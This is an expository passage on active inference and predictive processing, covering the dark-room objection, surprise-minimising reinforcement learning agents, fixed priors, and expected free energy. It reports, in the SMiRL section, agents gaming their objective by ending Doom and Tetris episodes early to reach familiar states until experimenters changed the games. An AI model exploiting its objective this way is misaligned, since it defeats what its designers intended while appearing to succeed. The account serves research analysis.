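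In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer the later version of the charge by arguing that animals make optimistic predictions and act to make them come true. For example, an animal continues to expect adequate blood sugar throughout a famine. Precision determines which predictions drive action in this way. Evolution sets it high for predictions about some bodily states, and habit and social learning raise it for other predictions. It falls when the expected outcome proves out of reach, so a child who thinks she is brilliant at mathematics but keeps failing will eventually revise that prediction. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that ordinary explanations are circular too, since "she gave because she wanted to be charitable" explains little. They consider their own account testable because, once a scientist has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations,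 the organism's behaviour has to follow from minimising long-run error.

Sun and Firestone begin their rejoinder by adding a nutrient drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body requires to the room, and they call the result the Homeostatic Room. All the bodily predictions now come true, yet people would still want to leave. A defender can add further optimistic predictions about friends and hikes. According to Sun and Firestone, this reintroduces desires under another name, because a prediction counts as optimistic only if the person wants what is predicted.

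A later defence of the framework, *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, also rejects the word "optimistic", because by the same reasoning an agent that sought out dark rooms would be "optimistically" expecting to sit in the dark. This criticism does not affect the role of precision, but it confirms that calling the predictions optimistic does not help to identify them.

Pessimistic predictions are a harder problem for the theory. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch, but if predictions tend to fulfil themselves, this person should drink more. A plausible reply is that only precise predictions engage the reflexes, and a forecast about the evening does not produce precise predictions about the arm lifting a glass. However, nobody has measured this difference in precision independently of what the person goes on to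 do. The claim that the theory is testable has the same problem. The theory would be testable if researchers could establish an animal's initial expectations first and then derive its behaviour from them. If they infer the expectations from the behaviour, Sun and Firestone's objection still applies.

Klein's unpublished comment on the exchange, *Predictive Processing* (2020), concerns mechanism rather than behaviour. In the usual version of predictive coding, higher areas receive only the error. Klein imagines opening the front door to find an elephant. An error signal that registers only "wrong" would require many rounds of guessing, and an animal facing a lion has no time for that. A signal detailed enough to identify the elephant could have carried the whole image instead. He accepts that the trade-off favours prediction in particular circuits, but argues that a model can reproduce behaviour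 exactly without identifying what the brain does.

### Agents rewarded for familiar states

The dispute over animals is hard to settle because nobody can remove an animal's inherited expectations. An artificial agent can start without any. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained such agents by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their reward was

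r = ln p(state)

The agent is rewarded for reaching states that are probable under a simple statistical model, which it fits to the states it has met so far in the current episode (one run of a game or simulation). The reward is therefore the negative of surprise and contains no information about the task. In the basic version, the model starts afresh each episode.

In Tetris, for example, the model recorded how often each cell of a board 4 cells wide and 10 high had been full. A cell that has been full half the time adds 0.69 to the agent's surprise whether it is full or empty next. One that has been empty nine times out of ten adds 0.11 if it is empty again and 2.30 if it is full. A board that stays nearly empty therefore produces little surprise, and a board that stayed full would produce equally little if the game allowed it. The agent also received the model's current parameters as an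 input, so it could learn actions that would make later states more familiar.

Berseth and colleagues chose settings in which things happen even if the agent does nothing. Pieces fall in Tetris, and enemies throw fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid robot faced one of three situations: sliding towards a cliff, standing on a platform that moved backwards at a metre per second, or balancing on a pedestal while random forces and flying boxes struck it. The researchers compared the agent with two novelty-seeking programs (ICM and RND) and with an "oracle" trained on the true reward of the task. They averaged the Tetris and Doom results over 6 runs with different random seeds, and the humanoid results over 12.

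After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, performing on a par with the oracle. The novelty seekers arranged the blocks in increasingly varied patterns, and their scores got worse. In Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. The humanoid braced itself against the ground at the cliff edge, jumped forward to stay on the moving platform and kept its place on the pedestal, while novelty seekers threw themselves off the cliff and the pedestal. The pedestal task directly tests the behavioural definition of goal-directedness, because the humanoid kept returning to a narrow set of postures when objects knocked it out of them, even though nobody had specified those postures as a target.

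According to an appendix, this success depended partly on changes to the games. In early training, the Doom agents learned to end the episode as quickly as possible, because that returned them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to turn on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. The Tetris agents rapidly stacked their pieces in a single tower, which ended the game with little variety on the board. To prevent this, the experimenters made the game clear the board after a loss and continue the same episode with the same memory, so that losing made the cells alternate between full and empty. Without these changes, the agents could keep surprise low by dying early, a form of the dark-room problem. The humanoid depended less on such changes. With episodes of fixed length, it still learned to fall less on the cliff and the pedestal, though it struggled on the moving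 platform.

The experiments are evidence about the objective but not about the brain, because the agents were trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN for the games and TRPO for the humanoid) and have nothing resembling a reflex arc or a hierarchy of error signals. They also skip most of the inference that free energy is meant to make possible, because in most tasks they observe the relevant state directly and can compute its surprise under their model.

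The model in SMiRL also ignores the order of events. A cell that switched between full and empty at every step would add 0.69 nats of surprise each time, even though anyone who remembered the previous frame could predict it with certainty. SMiRL agents therefore seek repetition. This limits how far one can generalise from them, because an agent with a model of how one state leads to the next could keep its surprise low in a world full of regular change.

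### Where minimising surprise produces nothing useful

To find which environments suit their method, Berseth and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the states reached by random play, by the novelty seeker RND and by their own SMiRL, over three seeds. They then subtracted the random-play entropy from each trained agent's entropy and added the two differences to get what they call the relative entropy gap. The gap is negative where the environment is already disorderly and an agent can reduce the disorder, and positive where little happens until an agent causes changes.

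| Game | Random play | Novelty seeker | SMiRL | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 206.5 | 208.4 | 196.3 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 | 14.3 |

Both Doom scenarios also had negative gaps. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do well in such environments and poorly in most Atari games, which include all but the first game in the table. Researchers must train both agents before they can calculate this measure, so it is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee bold play. In Assault, the agent hid at the left of the screen, though it shot ships well from there. In River Raid, another Atari game, it ended with higher entropy than random play, so it failed even at its own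 objective of lowering entropy.

Berseth and colleagues used a maze called the haunted house to test whether agents would accept surprise early on if it meant less later. Enemies pursue the agent, which can escape through a series of doors to a safe room. The doors move between episodes, so searching for them brings unfamiliar views. An agent that only minimised surprise did not explore enough to find the room. When the researchers added a bonus for going to places it had rarely visited, the agent learned to search for the doors. Its surprise was higher at first and much lower once it was safe.

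This gives qualified support to Seth and colleagues. Minimising surprise over a whole episode can favour leaving a familiar place, and an agent can learn to do so. But the agent in the haunted house had enemies behind it, and it found the better policy only with an added reward for novelty, which opposes minimising surprise. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's gait on the moving platform.

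*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tests surprise-minimising agents in two small worlds. In one, butterflies moved about at random, and the agent learned to catch them, which left fewer things moving. The other was a deliberate version of the dark room, a maze in which nothing moved except the agent, and there the agent stood still. An agent trained to maximise surprise explored the maze and reached the maze's goal, but avoided the butterflies.

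Hugessen and colleagues then let an agent choose at the start of each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It learned which choice to make from the score

f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

where H is the entropy of the states visited in an episode. The score is high when the agent has changed the amount of disorder a great deal in either direction, which a program acting at random cannot do. With this score the agent found the goal in the maze, as the surprise maximiser had, and it could also learn to catch butterflies. The remedy abandons pure surprise minimisation, since in the maze the agent was being paid for the opposite.

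*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) formally defines a dark room as a state whose observations have the lowest possible entropy. Novelty seekers can instead get stuck at a "noisy TV", a source of endless random change that teaches them nothing. The method sets a surprise minimiser against a surprise maximiser so that neither can settle in its respective trap. Hugessen and colleagues report that training tends to be unstable in such contests.

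### Predictability as the default goal

An agent that minimises surprise and has no other expectations seeks the most predictable inputs its actions can secure. In a static world, it would find these in a dark room, so the dark-room objection to the theory is correct about such an agent. In a changing world, the same objective can produce skilled behaviour if the agent can control the changes and has no easier way to avoid them. Control is useful to the agent as a means of making its inputs predictable. If it cannot influence a disturbance, it can only move away, shut the disturbance out or learn to predict it.

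Beyond this, the goal depends on the agent's surroundings and senses. Thornton illustrated the role of the senses in the 2012 conversation with imaginary robot cameras at a football ground, all minimising surprise while facing the same patch of pink. One expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. Another expects neighbouring pixels to differ, so it wanders off, finds a tartan flag in a back room and stares at it. A third understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Clark replied that selection would eliminate the robots with useless expectations. That may be true of animals, but a machine's expectations come from its designers and training data, and nothing ensures that they suit its survival.

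Berseth and colleagues conclude that a designer could steer an agent's behaviour by choosing its sensors, because an agent will not act to prevent a change it cannot sense. They also steered an agent more directly, by filling its memory before a game of Tetris with pictures of the board they wanted, a box in one case and a checkerboard in another. The reward formula stayed the same, but the agent now found the pattern familiar and arranged the falling pieces to match it.

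## How expectations come to work as goals

Berseth and colleagues got a surprise-minimising Tetris agent to build a checkerboard by filling its memory with checkerboards. Any goal such a system has beyond predictability must likewise take the form of an expectation it already holds.

The checkerboard memory is a fragile way to instil a goal, because the agent keeps adding the boards it actually sees to that memory. If it saw enough other boards, it would come to find those familiar instead. For a goal to last, the expectation behind it must persist even when the agent's observations contradict it.

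### Fixed priors

A fixed prior is an expectation that evidence does not revise, so when the two conflict, the system can remove the error only by changing the world. Kulveit's example, in his interview with Filan, is body temperature. When a person's temperature drops, the brain cannot accept the lower reading as normal. The error lasts until the person warms up, and meanwhile it favours whatever would warm them. A want likewise persists until it is satisfied, then stops driving behaviour.

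Kulveit finds the name "fixed prior" unfortunate, since a prior in statistics is usually a starting point that evidence revises. Suppose an animal starts out expecting 37 degrees and gives that value the weight of ten readings. After ten readings of 34 degrees, it expects 35.5, and after ninety it expects 34.3. If the starting value had the weight of a million readings, ninety readings of 34 would lower the expectation by less than a thousandth of a degree. A fixed prior is the limiting case, in which the starting value has unlimited weight.

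A prior can be fixed without being precise. It is fixed if the prior expectation η never changes, while its precision determines how close the belief μ stays to η at any moment. In the earlier temperature example, η stayed at 37 for both animals, so even the one with the imprecise prior eventually warmed up when nothing opposed it.

A fixed expectation works as a goal only if something acts to reduce the error. If an engineer froze the output of one unit in an ordinary predictive network, the other units would learn to ignore it, because a value that never changes carries no information about the next input. The network would then contain a false belief but no goal. In active inference, reflexes reduce the error when the expectation concerns the position of a limb. When the expectation is of being warm an hour from now, the brain must also take that state as given and work out which actions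 would probably lead to it.

### When the expectation can also learn

Many expectations are neither fixed nor wholly at the mercy of the evidence. A simple model illustrates what happens to them. Let the sensed value s move towards the expectation η at rate a, because the system acts, while η moves towards s at rate b, because the system learns:

ds/dt = a(η − s)

dη/dt = b(s − η)

The gap between s and η shrinks until they are equal. The sum aη + bs stays constant throughout, because the changes in its two parts cancel. Both quantities must therefore settle at

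(a·η₀ + b·s₀)/(a + b)

where η₀ and s₀ are the starting values. Take an expectation of 37 degrees and a body at 34. If a is nine times b, both settle at 36.7, so the body has done most of the moving and the expectation has worked mainly as a goal. If b is nine times a, both settle at 34.3, and the expectation has worked mainly as a belief. With b at zero the expectation is a fixed prior and the body reaches 37. With a at zero the system is a passive observer that comes to expect 34.

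The same two numbers appeared in the earlier temperature table, but there they were beliefs about a body that was still at 34 degrees and would later warm up. Here the body itself stops at 34.3 degrees, and no error remains to drive the animal to warm it further.

Learning weakens a goal more when the environment constantly works against it. Suppose the cold keeps pulling an animal's body temperature towards 34 degrees. With a fixed prior of 37, the animal settles somewhere between 34 and 37, depending on how strongly it acts. But if its expectation adjusts to experience at all, however slowly, the expectation keeps falling towards the body's actual temperature, the animal's efforts weaken, and both expectation and temperature eventually reach 34. By the same reasoning, an animal in a long enough famine would learn to expect starvation and stop looking for food, unless its expectation of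 being fed were fixed or something kept restoring it.

The model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a and b in an animal and real learning rates are unlikely to be constant.

### Kulveit's evolutionary conjecture

If animals have fixed priors, natural selection must have provided them. Kulveit offers what he calls a guess about how. Animals used chemicals in the blood and other regulatory circuits to control their internal states long before any animal had a large brain. He suggests that when a general-purpose predictor evolved, connecting it to these circuits was easier than building goals into it from scratch. The predictor would receive signals about the state of the body as another sensory input, and some of its expectations about those signals would be fixed.

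This would greatly reduce what the genome has to specify. Kulveit thinks DNA can hold enough information to make an animal seek food and a mate, keep its body intact and perhaps, in a social species, seek high status. The predictor has to learn more specific goals, such as which career a person should take, because DNA doesn't have room for them.

In his example, someone who has often been outside at 10 degrees comes to believe that they typically wear a sweater or jacket in such weather. This belief leads them to predict that they will pick up the jacket on the way out, and they do. The belief has become a derived goal, a learned expectation that guides action because it once served a fixed one.

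A person who expects to be warm can come to expect to wear a jacket by ordinary inference. Suppose they have worn a jacket on half of all cold days, and were warm on 90 per cent of the days with a jacket and 10 per cent of the days without one. They initially give wearing a jacket a probability of 0.5, but taking it as given that they will be warm raises this to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. If they then act on the new expectation, they will wear a jacket on most cold days, and the expectation will become accurate even without assuming warmth. The habit then no longer depends on the inference that produced it, so Kulveit says that the link to the evolved expectation is needed mainly to start the process.

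Derived goals can be only distantly related to the body. Kulveit suggests that expecting to have a jacket may be one of many small reasons why he prefers capitalism to socialism, since capitalism lets him buy one in a shop. He also uses the conjecture to explain why people with similar bodies want different things. They learn from different experiences. A child who grows up in an unstable home, for example, may learn different expectations about risk.

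Kulveit sketched a similar picture in an earlier essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. It describes subsystems that each track one variable, such as hunger or social status, "predict" its desirable state and signal an error when the prediction fails. Kulveit calls this a best guess and warns that he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience.

The conjecture is plausible for temperature and food, which animals without much of a brain do regulate. It is less plausible for social status. As the essay notes, tracking status seems to take a lot of computation, so a circuit older than the predictor is unlikely to do it alone. Either the desire for status is largely learned, or some fixed priors concern things that only the predictor can recognise. In the second case, the genome must somehow identify those things in the predictor's own terms, and the conjecture was attractive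 because it seemed to avoid that problem.

### Teaching a car to expect the hilltop

An experimenter can also instil expectations directly, as Friston and colleagues did in 2009 with a simulated hill-climbing car. In reinforcement learning, a programmer would typically reward the car for reaching the parking spot, and the car would have to learn on its own to reverse up the opposite hill first. Friston and colleagues instead exposed the car to an environment where it always ended up at the parking spot.

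They did this in four steps:

1. They described the desired result as a narrow bell curve over the car's position and velocity, centred on the parking spot.
2. They added forces to the landscape and used a computer search to adjust them until a car that did nothing would end up distributed roughly according to that curve. The forces carried it away from the spot at first, up the opposite hill, and then back to the spot.
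3. They ran 16 training trials in this landscape with the car's ability to act switched off. Random pushes knocked the car away from the parking spot and the added forces returned it. By the end, the car's estimates of the forces had come close to the true values.
4. They removed the added forces, switched action on and prevented any further learning.

The car still expected the forces that had carried it to the hilltop. Whenever its motion differed from what those forces would have produced, it registered an error, which its engine acted to reduce. This took the car up the opposite hill and then to the parking spot, where the engine had to keep pushing gently to stop it sliding down the ordinary landscape.

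Preventing further learning in the last step amounts to setting b to zero. Friston and colleagues write that it would be interesting to see the car adapt to the ordinary landscape, but they did not let it. On the two-rate model, a car that kept learning would gradually come to expect the ordinary landscape, and its tendency to climb would weaken. Friston and colleagues also made the learning easier by giving the car the correct form of the equations, so it only had to estimate the numbers in them.

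The claim that the car needed no reward is correct about the car itself, which has no reward signal and no estimate of how valuable each state is, and which learns only to predict during training. But the claim is misleading about the procedure as a whole, because Friston and colleagues specified the outcome they wanted and used a computer search to find forces that would bring it about. They acknowledge that critics could say they had done all the hard work by creating the training landscape. They reply that the agent still has no policy to optimise, because "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent".

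They add that in nature nobody has a desired outcome in mind, and the only desirable states are those that an animal of a given kind can frequent. No experimenter then has to choose the outcome, but something still has to produce expectations that keep the animal alive. Natural selection may well do this, in place of the computer search that produced the car's expectations, but the simulation does not model selection.

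Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, describe the car's training as supervised learning. They then turn to what they call a harder problem, in which the agent has only a function that labels states as attractive or costly. They conclude that the best policies correspond to prior expectations about how hidden states will unfold, which action then fulfils. The goal is still an expectation, but the labels carry much the same information as a simple reward.

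### Whether a goal can be a kind of belief

On the Humean view, named after David Hume, a person acts only if they have both a belief about how things are and a separate desire. The fixed-prior account has no separate desires. Yon, Heyes and Press call this a "desert landscape" view of the mind in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020). On this account, a hungry rat expects not to be hungry later, so it expects to press a lever, and it presses the lever because it expects to.

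Colin Klein has objected to this view in several works, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) summarise in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. One of his objections concerns how people choose between several possible actions. If each action has a probability of success and a value, comparing them is fairly simple. Without values, a person would need a long series of conditional predictions about what they will do in each combination of circumstances.

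Another of Klein's objections concerns changes in what people want. Suppose a person drinks because they predict "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To produce action, this prediction must resist revision. Otherwise the person could treat a period of going thirsty as evidence against it and give it up. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, they should stop expecting to drink it. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need countless other exceptions too. For a Humean, the person stops wanting the water, and their beliefs stay responsive to the evidence.

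The objection is strong against an account that fixes predictions about particular actions, but weaker against Kulveit's version, which fixes expectations about the body. Suppose the brain holds fixed expectations of being hydrated and well, and learns which actions lead there. Once the person learns that the water causes illness, drinking it no longer fits with being well, so the derived expectation of drinking it weakens without any special exception. The account still has to explain how the brain weighs thirst against the risk of illness when clean water isn't available. It also has to allow for people who share all their factual beliefs but want different things. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis on this second point: "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief.

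Yon and colleagues make a different point, that the brain cannot use the same prediction both to drive action and to keep track of what the sensory evidence shows, because a prediction drives action only if the brain gives it more weight than the evidence against it. While someone reaches for a mug, a single state cannot represent both that their hand is at their side and that they would like it to be on the mug. Yet people do monitor their movements, and they correct a reach midway when something unexpectedly disturbs it.

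In the earlier elbow example, the belief that moved the arm most strongly was also the worst estimate of the arm's position. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same objection about speech movements, and adds that people can clearly believe one outcome is most likely while wanting another.

The philosopher Andy Clark has replied to such critics by treating desires as predictions with a different form and timescale. According to Junker and colleagues, his view is that a person predicts what they would observe if they acted in a certain way, and the precision of this prediction gives it motivational force. The brain could then represent the hand at the person's side in one prediction and on the mug in another. This answers the objection about reaching, but it does so with separate states for the hand's current and desired positions. Yon and colleagues would welcome that separation.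 They accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and deny only that this could be true at every level.

Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence that people can feel driven to act without expecting a good outcome. People with a drug addiction can expect a substance to be unrewarding and still feel strongly compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel urges to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. This evidence doesn't rule out that the drive is itself a prediction. A defender of active inference could say that the person with the addiction makes two predictions, an accurate one that the drug will be unrewarding and a very precise one that they will take it. Testing this reply would again require an independent measure of precision.

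Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, favour the view that some predictions take priority over others in the brain's hierarchy. They call these predictions "first priors" and connect them with feelings, through which a person makes sense of a situation. First priors are similar to fixed priors. On this view, desire is a special role that some predictions play, so the view still needs an explanation of why those predictions have that role.

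### Predicting an outcome and preferring it

Many recent active inference models avoid these problems by using two probability distributions. One predicts which states will follow from a policy, a sequence of actions the agent is considering. The other is a prior preference, which assigns high probability to the states the agent wants. The agent revises its predictions with experience, but its preferences usually stay as the designer set them.

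Suppose a thirsty hiker comes to a fork. The hiker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of finding water on the left and a 10 per cent chance on the right. The hiker's preference gives water a probability of 0.95. For each path, the agent can calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its forecast from its preference:

risk = KL[predicted states || preferred states]

The risk is about 1.50 on the left and 2.38 on the right, so the hiker goes left while correctly expecting to find no water. (Risk is one part of expected free energy.)

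With a single distribution, the hiker would have to strongly expect water in order to look for it. Yon and colleagues quote a passage in which some of the theory's supporters describe desired outcomes as those an agent believes in advance it will obtain, but the hiker at the fork has no such belief. One can still call the preference a "prior belief" because it is a probability distribution, though it doesn't forecast what will happen or change in response to what happens.

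Junker and colleagues draw the same distinction between two versions of the theory, which they call optimistic and preference-based. In the optimistic version, agents act on favourable expectations about what they will observe. Junker and colleagues trace the preference-based version to models from 2015 that introduced expected free energy. They regard its agents as Humean because these agents can believe they are in one state while wanting to be in another. In their view, supporters of the theory must choose between using only one kind of mental state and explaining every aspect of action.

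They are right about the models, but a model that works well with two distributions does not show that the brain has two. The two versions also differ in what they predict about people. The wishful thinking that Kulveit expects follows naturally if one distribution represents both expectations and preferences, but not if there are two. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit also accepts that someone who strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about. This too follows naturally from a single distribution, whereas an agent with a separate preference distribution could predict failure and still work against it.

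### How the choice of preferences affects behaviour

If an agent has a separate preference distribution, someone or something has to specify it. Researchers have paid this step very little attention, according to Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025). Their paper, *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tests four ways of specifying the distribution in a simple task, in which an agent has to cross a nine-square grid from the top left corner to the bottom right.

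A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it over several, with more on the squares nearer the goal. Torresan and colleagues gave some agents a single preference for the whole episode. They gave others a different preference at each time step, a method called goal shaping, which provided a series of intermediate goals. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five steps. At the start of an episode, an agent could choose among 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which led to the goal.

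| | With goal shaping | Without goal shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard preference | All ten agents succeed in every episode from the eighth onwards | Goal reached 14.2% of the time |
| Soft preference | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout | Goal reached 15% of the time |

The percentages for the agents without shaping look worse than they are, because they appear to be shares of all time steps. The goal is four moves away and an episode has five steps, so an agent could be on the goal square for at most 20 per cent of the time. In most episodes after an early dip, at least 60 per cent of these agents reached the goal. The difference between 14.2 and 15 per cent is also small for groups of ten agents.

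The agents with intermediate goals did better because Torresan and colleagues had effectively given them the route, but these agents learned less about the grid. The agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes, so they might cope better if one were blocked.

The unshaped agents also sometimes rated sequences that missed the goal above sequences that reached it. Torresan and colleagues trace this to how the risk term treats uncertainty. Suppose a hard preference gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. An agent that is certain it will be on a wrong square incurs a risk of 4.61 for that step. If it considers all nine squares equally likely, the risk is only 1.91. A familiar route to the goal that passes through three wrong squares has a total risk of about 13.9. Four moves with completely uncertain outcomes total about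 7.6, so on risk alone the agent rates them above the route that works. Other terms in the calculation partly correct for this. The agents also chose each move by adding up the support for it across all sequences, which usually led them to the goal anyway.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy does not by itself produce goal-directed behaviour, and that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. The result supports this, because four agents with the same algorithm in the same grid behaved differently depending on the preferences they were given. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) similarly argues that priors would play the role of utilities in artificial agents, so giving those agents the right values would be no easier. Kulveit likewise sees fine-tuning a language model as an attempt to fix some of its expectations.

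### Preferences learned from experience

An agent could instead start without preferences and acquire them. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019) simulated agents that did this in a small world containing holes and a Frisbee. At first, the agents had no motive except to explore. As they learned which outcomes to prefer, they could become Frisbee-seekers or hole-seekers.

An agent can learn preferences by counting outcomes and preferring those that have occurred most often. Suppose it starts with one count for the hole and one for the Frisbee, then falls into the hole three times. Its preference for the hole rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It now plans to reach the hole, and each success adds another count, so an early accident can become a lasting goal.

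Sajid and colleagues developed the idea further in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021). Their agent, Pepper, receives no reward during training or testing. It learns a model of its world in training by minimising free energy, then forms preferences during testing. It chooses actions by weighing how well they satisfy those preferences against the value of exploring further. Pepper's goals come from its own history, so no designer has to list them.

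This removes the need for a designer to specify each goal, but it doesn't ensure that the goals will be good for the agent. Friston and colleagues' 2009 remark that rewards are just sensory states an agent visits frequently has the same problem, since a prisoner visits a cell every day without coming to regard it as a reward. In Kulveit's scheme, fixed priors would limit what an animal can learn to want. An animal that kept falling into holes would keep getting hurt, and its fixed expectation of an uninjured body would give it a reason to avoid holes, however familiar they became.

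## How future outcomes enter planning

An agent with preferences must choose between courses of action before observing their results. It cannot use variational free energy to compare them, because the formula requires an actual observation o. For example, someone choosing between two restaurants at noon is equally hungry whichever one they are considering, so their present prediction error is the same for both.

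The rule for action has the same limitation because it depends on ∂s/∂a, the effect of an action on the input at that moment, while most plans achieve their goals later. The hill-climbing car could take its detour only because it had been trained to expect the whole route. An agent without a stored route has to compare possible futures.

### Scoring policies

Most active inference models of planning make the comparison in these steps:

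1. The agent lists the policies open to it. A policy is written π here, a letter that stood for precision earlier.
2. For each policy, it runs its generative model forward to predict the hidden states, q(s|π), and the outcomes, q(o|π).
3. It scores each policy by its expected free energy, G(π), summed over the time steps of the plan.
4. It chooses a policy with probability proportional to exp(−G).
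5. It takes the first action, observes the result, revises its beliefs by lowering variational free energy, and plans again.

In the fourth step, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one policy as another whose G is higher by 1. Many programs instead always take the most probable action.

### Two forms of the score

In its first form, expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = KL[q(o|π)||p\*(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

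- p\*(o) is the prior preference, here over outcomes.
- The divergence is the risk. For the hiker at the fork it compared hidden states, as it does in some versions of G.
- H(p(o|s)) is the entropy of the outcome once the hidden state is known, and E averages it over the states predicted under the policy. This is the ambiguity. A fuel gauge with a needle that jumps about has high ambiguity, because even a driver who knew how much petrol was left could not predict the reading.

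The second form is preference cost minus information gain:

G(π) = E[−ln p\*(o)] − I(s;o|π)

- E[−ln p\*(o)] is the preference cost, the average surprise of the predicted outcomes if one measures it against the preferences.
- I(s;o|π) is the information gain. It is the average divergence between what the agent would believe about the hidden states after seeing the outcome and what it believes beforehand.

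The two forms are equal if the agent can compute its posterior beliefs exactly. Risk is the expected negative log preference for the predicted outcomes minus the entropy of those outcomes, and information gain is that same entropy minus the ambiguity. Converting one form into the other therefore cancels the entropy.

An agent may also be unsure about the fixed parameters of its model, such as how often a certain door is locked. Many versions of G subtract another term, usually called novelty, for how much the agent expects to learn about these parameters.

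### A choice between two meals

Suppose an animal has a preference of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food. Option A is an unfamiliar tree that is equally likely to be bearing fruit or bare. The animal gets food only if the tree is bearing fruit, so a single visit reveals which it is. Option B is a familiar berry patch that provides food 80 per cent of the time, and the animal learns nothing new about the patch by visiting it.

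| | A: unfamiliar tree | B: berry patch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of food | 50% | 80% |
| Risk | 0.511 | 0.044 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.500 |
| Preference cost | 1.204 | 0.545 |
| Information gain | 0.693 | 0 |
| G | 0.511 | 0.545 |

G is lower for the tree, so the animal picks the tree. On preference cost alone it would pick the berries by a wide margin, but the tree's information gain of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2, for a fact with two equally likely answers) reverses the choice. In the first form of G, G is higher for the berry patch because the patch is ambiguous, meaning that its yield would stay unpredictable whatever the animal knew.

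The scores are close, so an animal that chooses with probability proportional to exp(−G) goes to the tree only 51 per cent of the time. Raising its preference for food from 0.90 to 0.91 gives the berries the lower score. How curious such an agent appears therefore depends heavily on how sharply the modeller specifies its preferences.

G also does not depend on whether the information is useful. The tree would have the same score even if this were the animal's last meal and the animal could never use what it learned.

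### Where the information term comes from

Supporters of active inference have presented this curiosity as a strength of the theory. In reinforcement learning, programmers often add a bonus for exploration by hand, as Berseth and colleagues did for their agent in the haunted house. In active inference, the drive to explore is supposed to follow from the same principle as perception. The food example shows that an agent that minimises G can be curious, but the theory explains that curiosity only if it requires agents to minimise G in particular.

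The usual argument that agents choose policies to minimise expected free energy is a proof by contradiction. According to the free energy principle, everything about an agent changes to minimise free energy, including its beliefs about what it will do. If the agent did not expect to choose policies that minimise free energy in the future, it would choose policies that fail to do so, which contradicts the principle. Since the agent cannot know its future observations, it has to minimise the free energy it expects.

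Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument does not say which formula measures the free energy of the future. They ask for a formula with two properties of the original. It should compare posterior beliefs with the generative model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. Their candidate, the free energy of the future, has both. It differs from G in one place:

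free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p\*(o,s)]

G = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p\*(o,s)]

Here p\*(o,s) is the generative model with the agent's preferences built in. The free energy of the future uses the beliefs the agent would hold after seeing the outcome, as variational free energy does, while G uses its beliefs before seeing it. G therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity in G comes from how G is defined.

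The substitution also means that G, unlike variational free energy, is not an upper bound on surprise. With accurate inference, G is at most the average surprise measured against the preferences. For the tree, G is 0.511 and the average surprise is 1.204. An agent can therefore lower G by seeking information while its surprise stays high.

According to Millidge and colleagues, an agent that minimises the free energy of the future explores as little as possible. The effect is milder in the food example. With exact inference, the free energy of the future equals the preference cost, which is 1.204 for the tree and 0.545 for the berries. The animal therefore takes the berries, but it is indifferent to information rather than averse to it. Splitting the formula into accuracy and complexity reveals a penalty on information gain, but an equal saving in the accuracy term cancels it.

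They also proposed replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the predicted states and outcomes diverge from the desired ones. This score can be split into terms that include the same information term as G, and they infer that agents using it would explore in the same way. The food example contradicts this. With exact inference, the score reduces to the risk alone, which is 0.511 for the tree and 0.044 for the berries, so the animal again takes the berries. The other terms can offset the information term, so its presence doesn't guarantee that an agent will explore.

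None of this counts against using G in practice, as Millidge and colleagues say. They also limit their argument to discrete-time models and accept that curiosity might have a principled origin in continuous time.

### The same gap from another direction

Kenny (2026) reached a similar result without setting out to criticise G. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, which first appeared in November 2025, he tries to separate active inference from the free energy principle and rebuild it with standard machine learning tools. He asks what happens if one simply averages variational free energy over future observations.

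Done without approximation, with preferences over hidden states, the average comes to

KL[q(s|π)||p(s)] + H[q(o|π)]

where p(s) is the distribution of states the agent prefers and H[q(o|π)] is the entropy of the observations it predicts. This is the free energy of the future in another form. Here the second term does discourage exploration, since it is smallest when the agent already knows what it will observe, and an observation it already knows can teach it nothing. An agent with weak preferences would be drawn back to the dark room.

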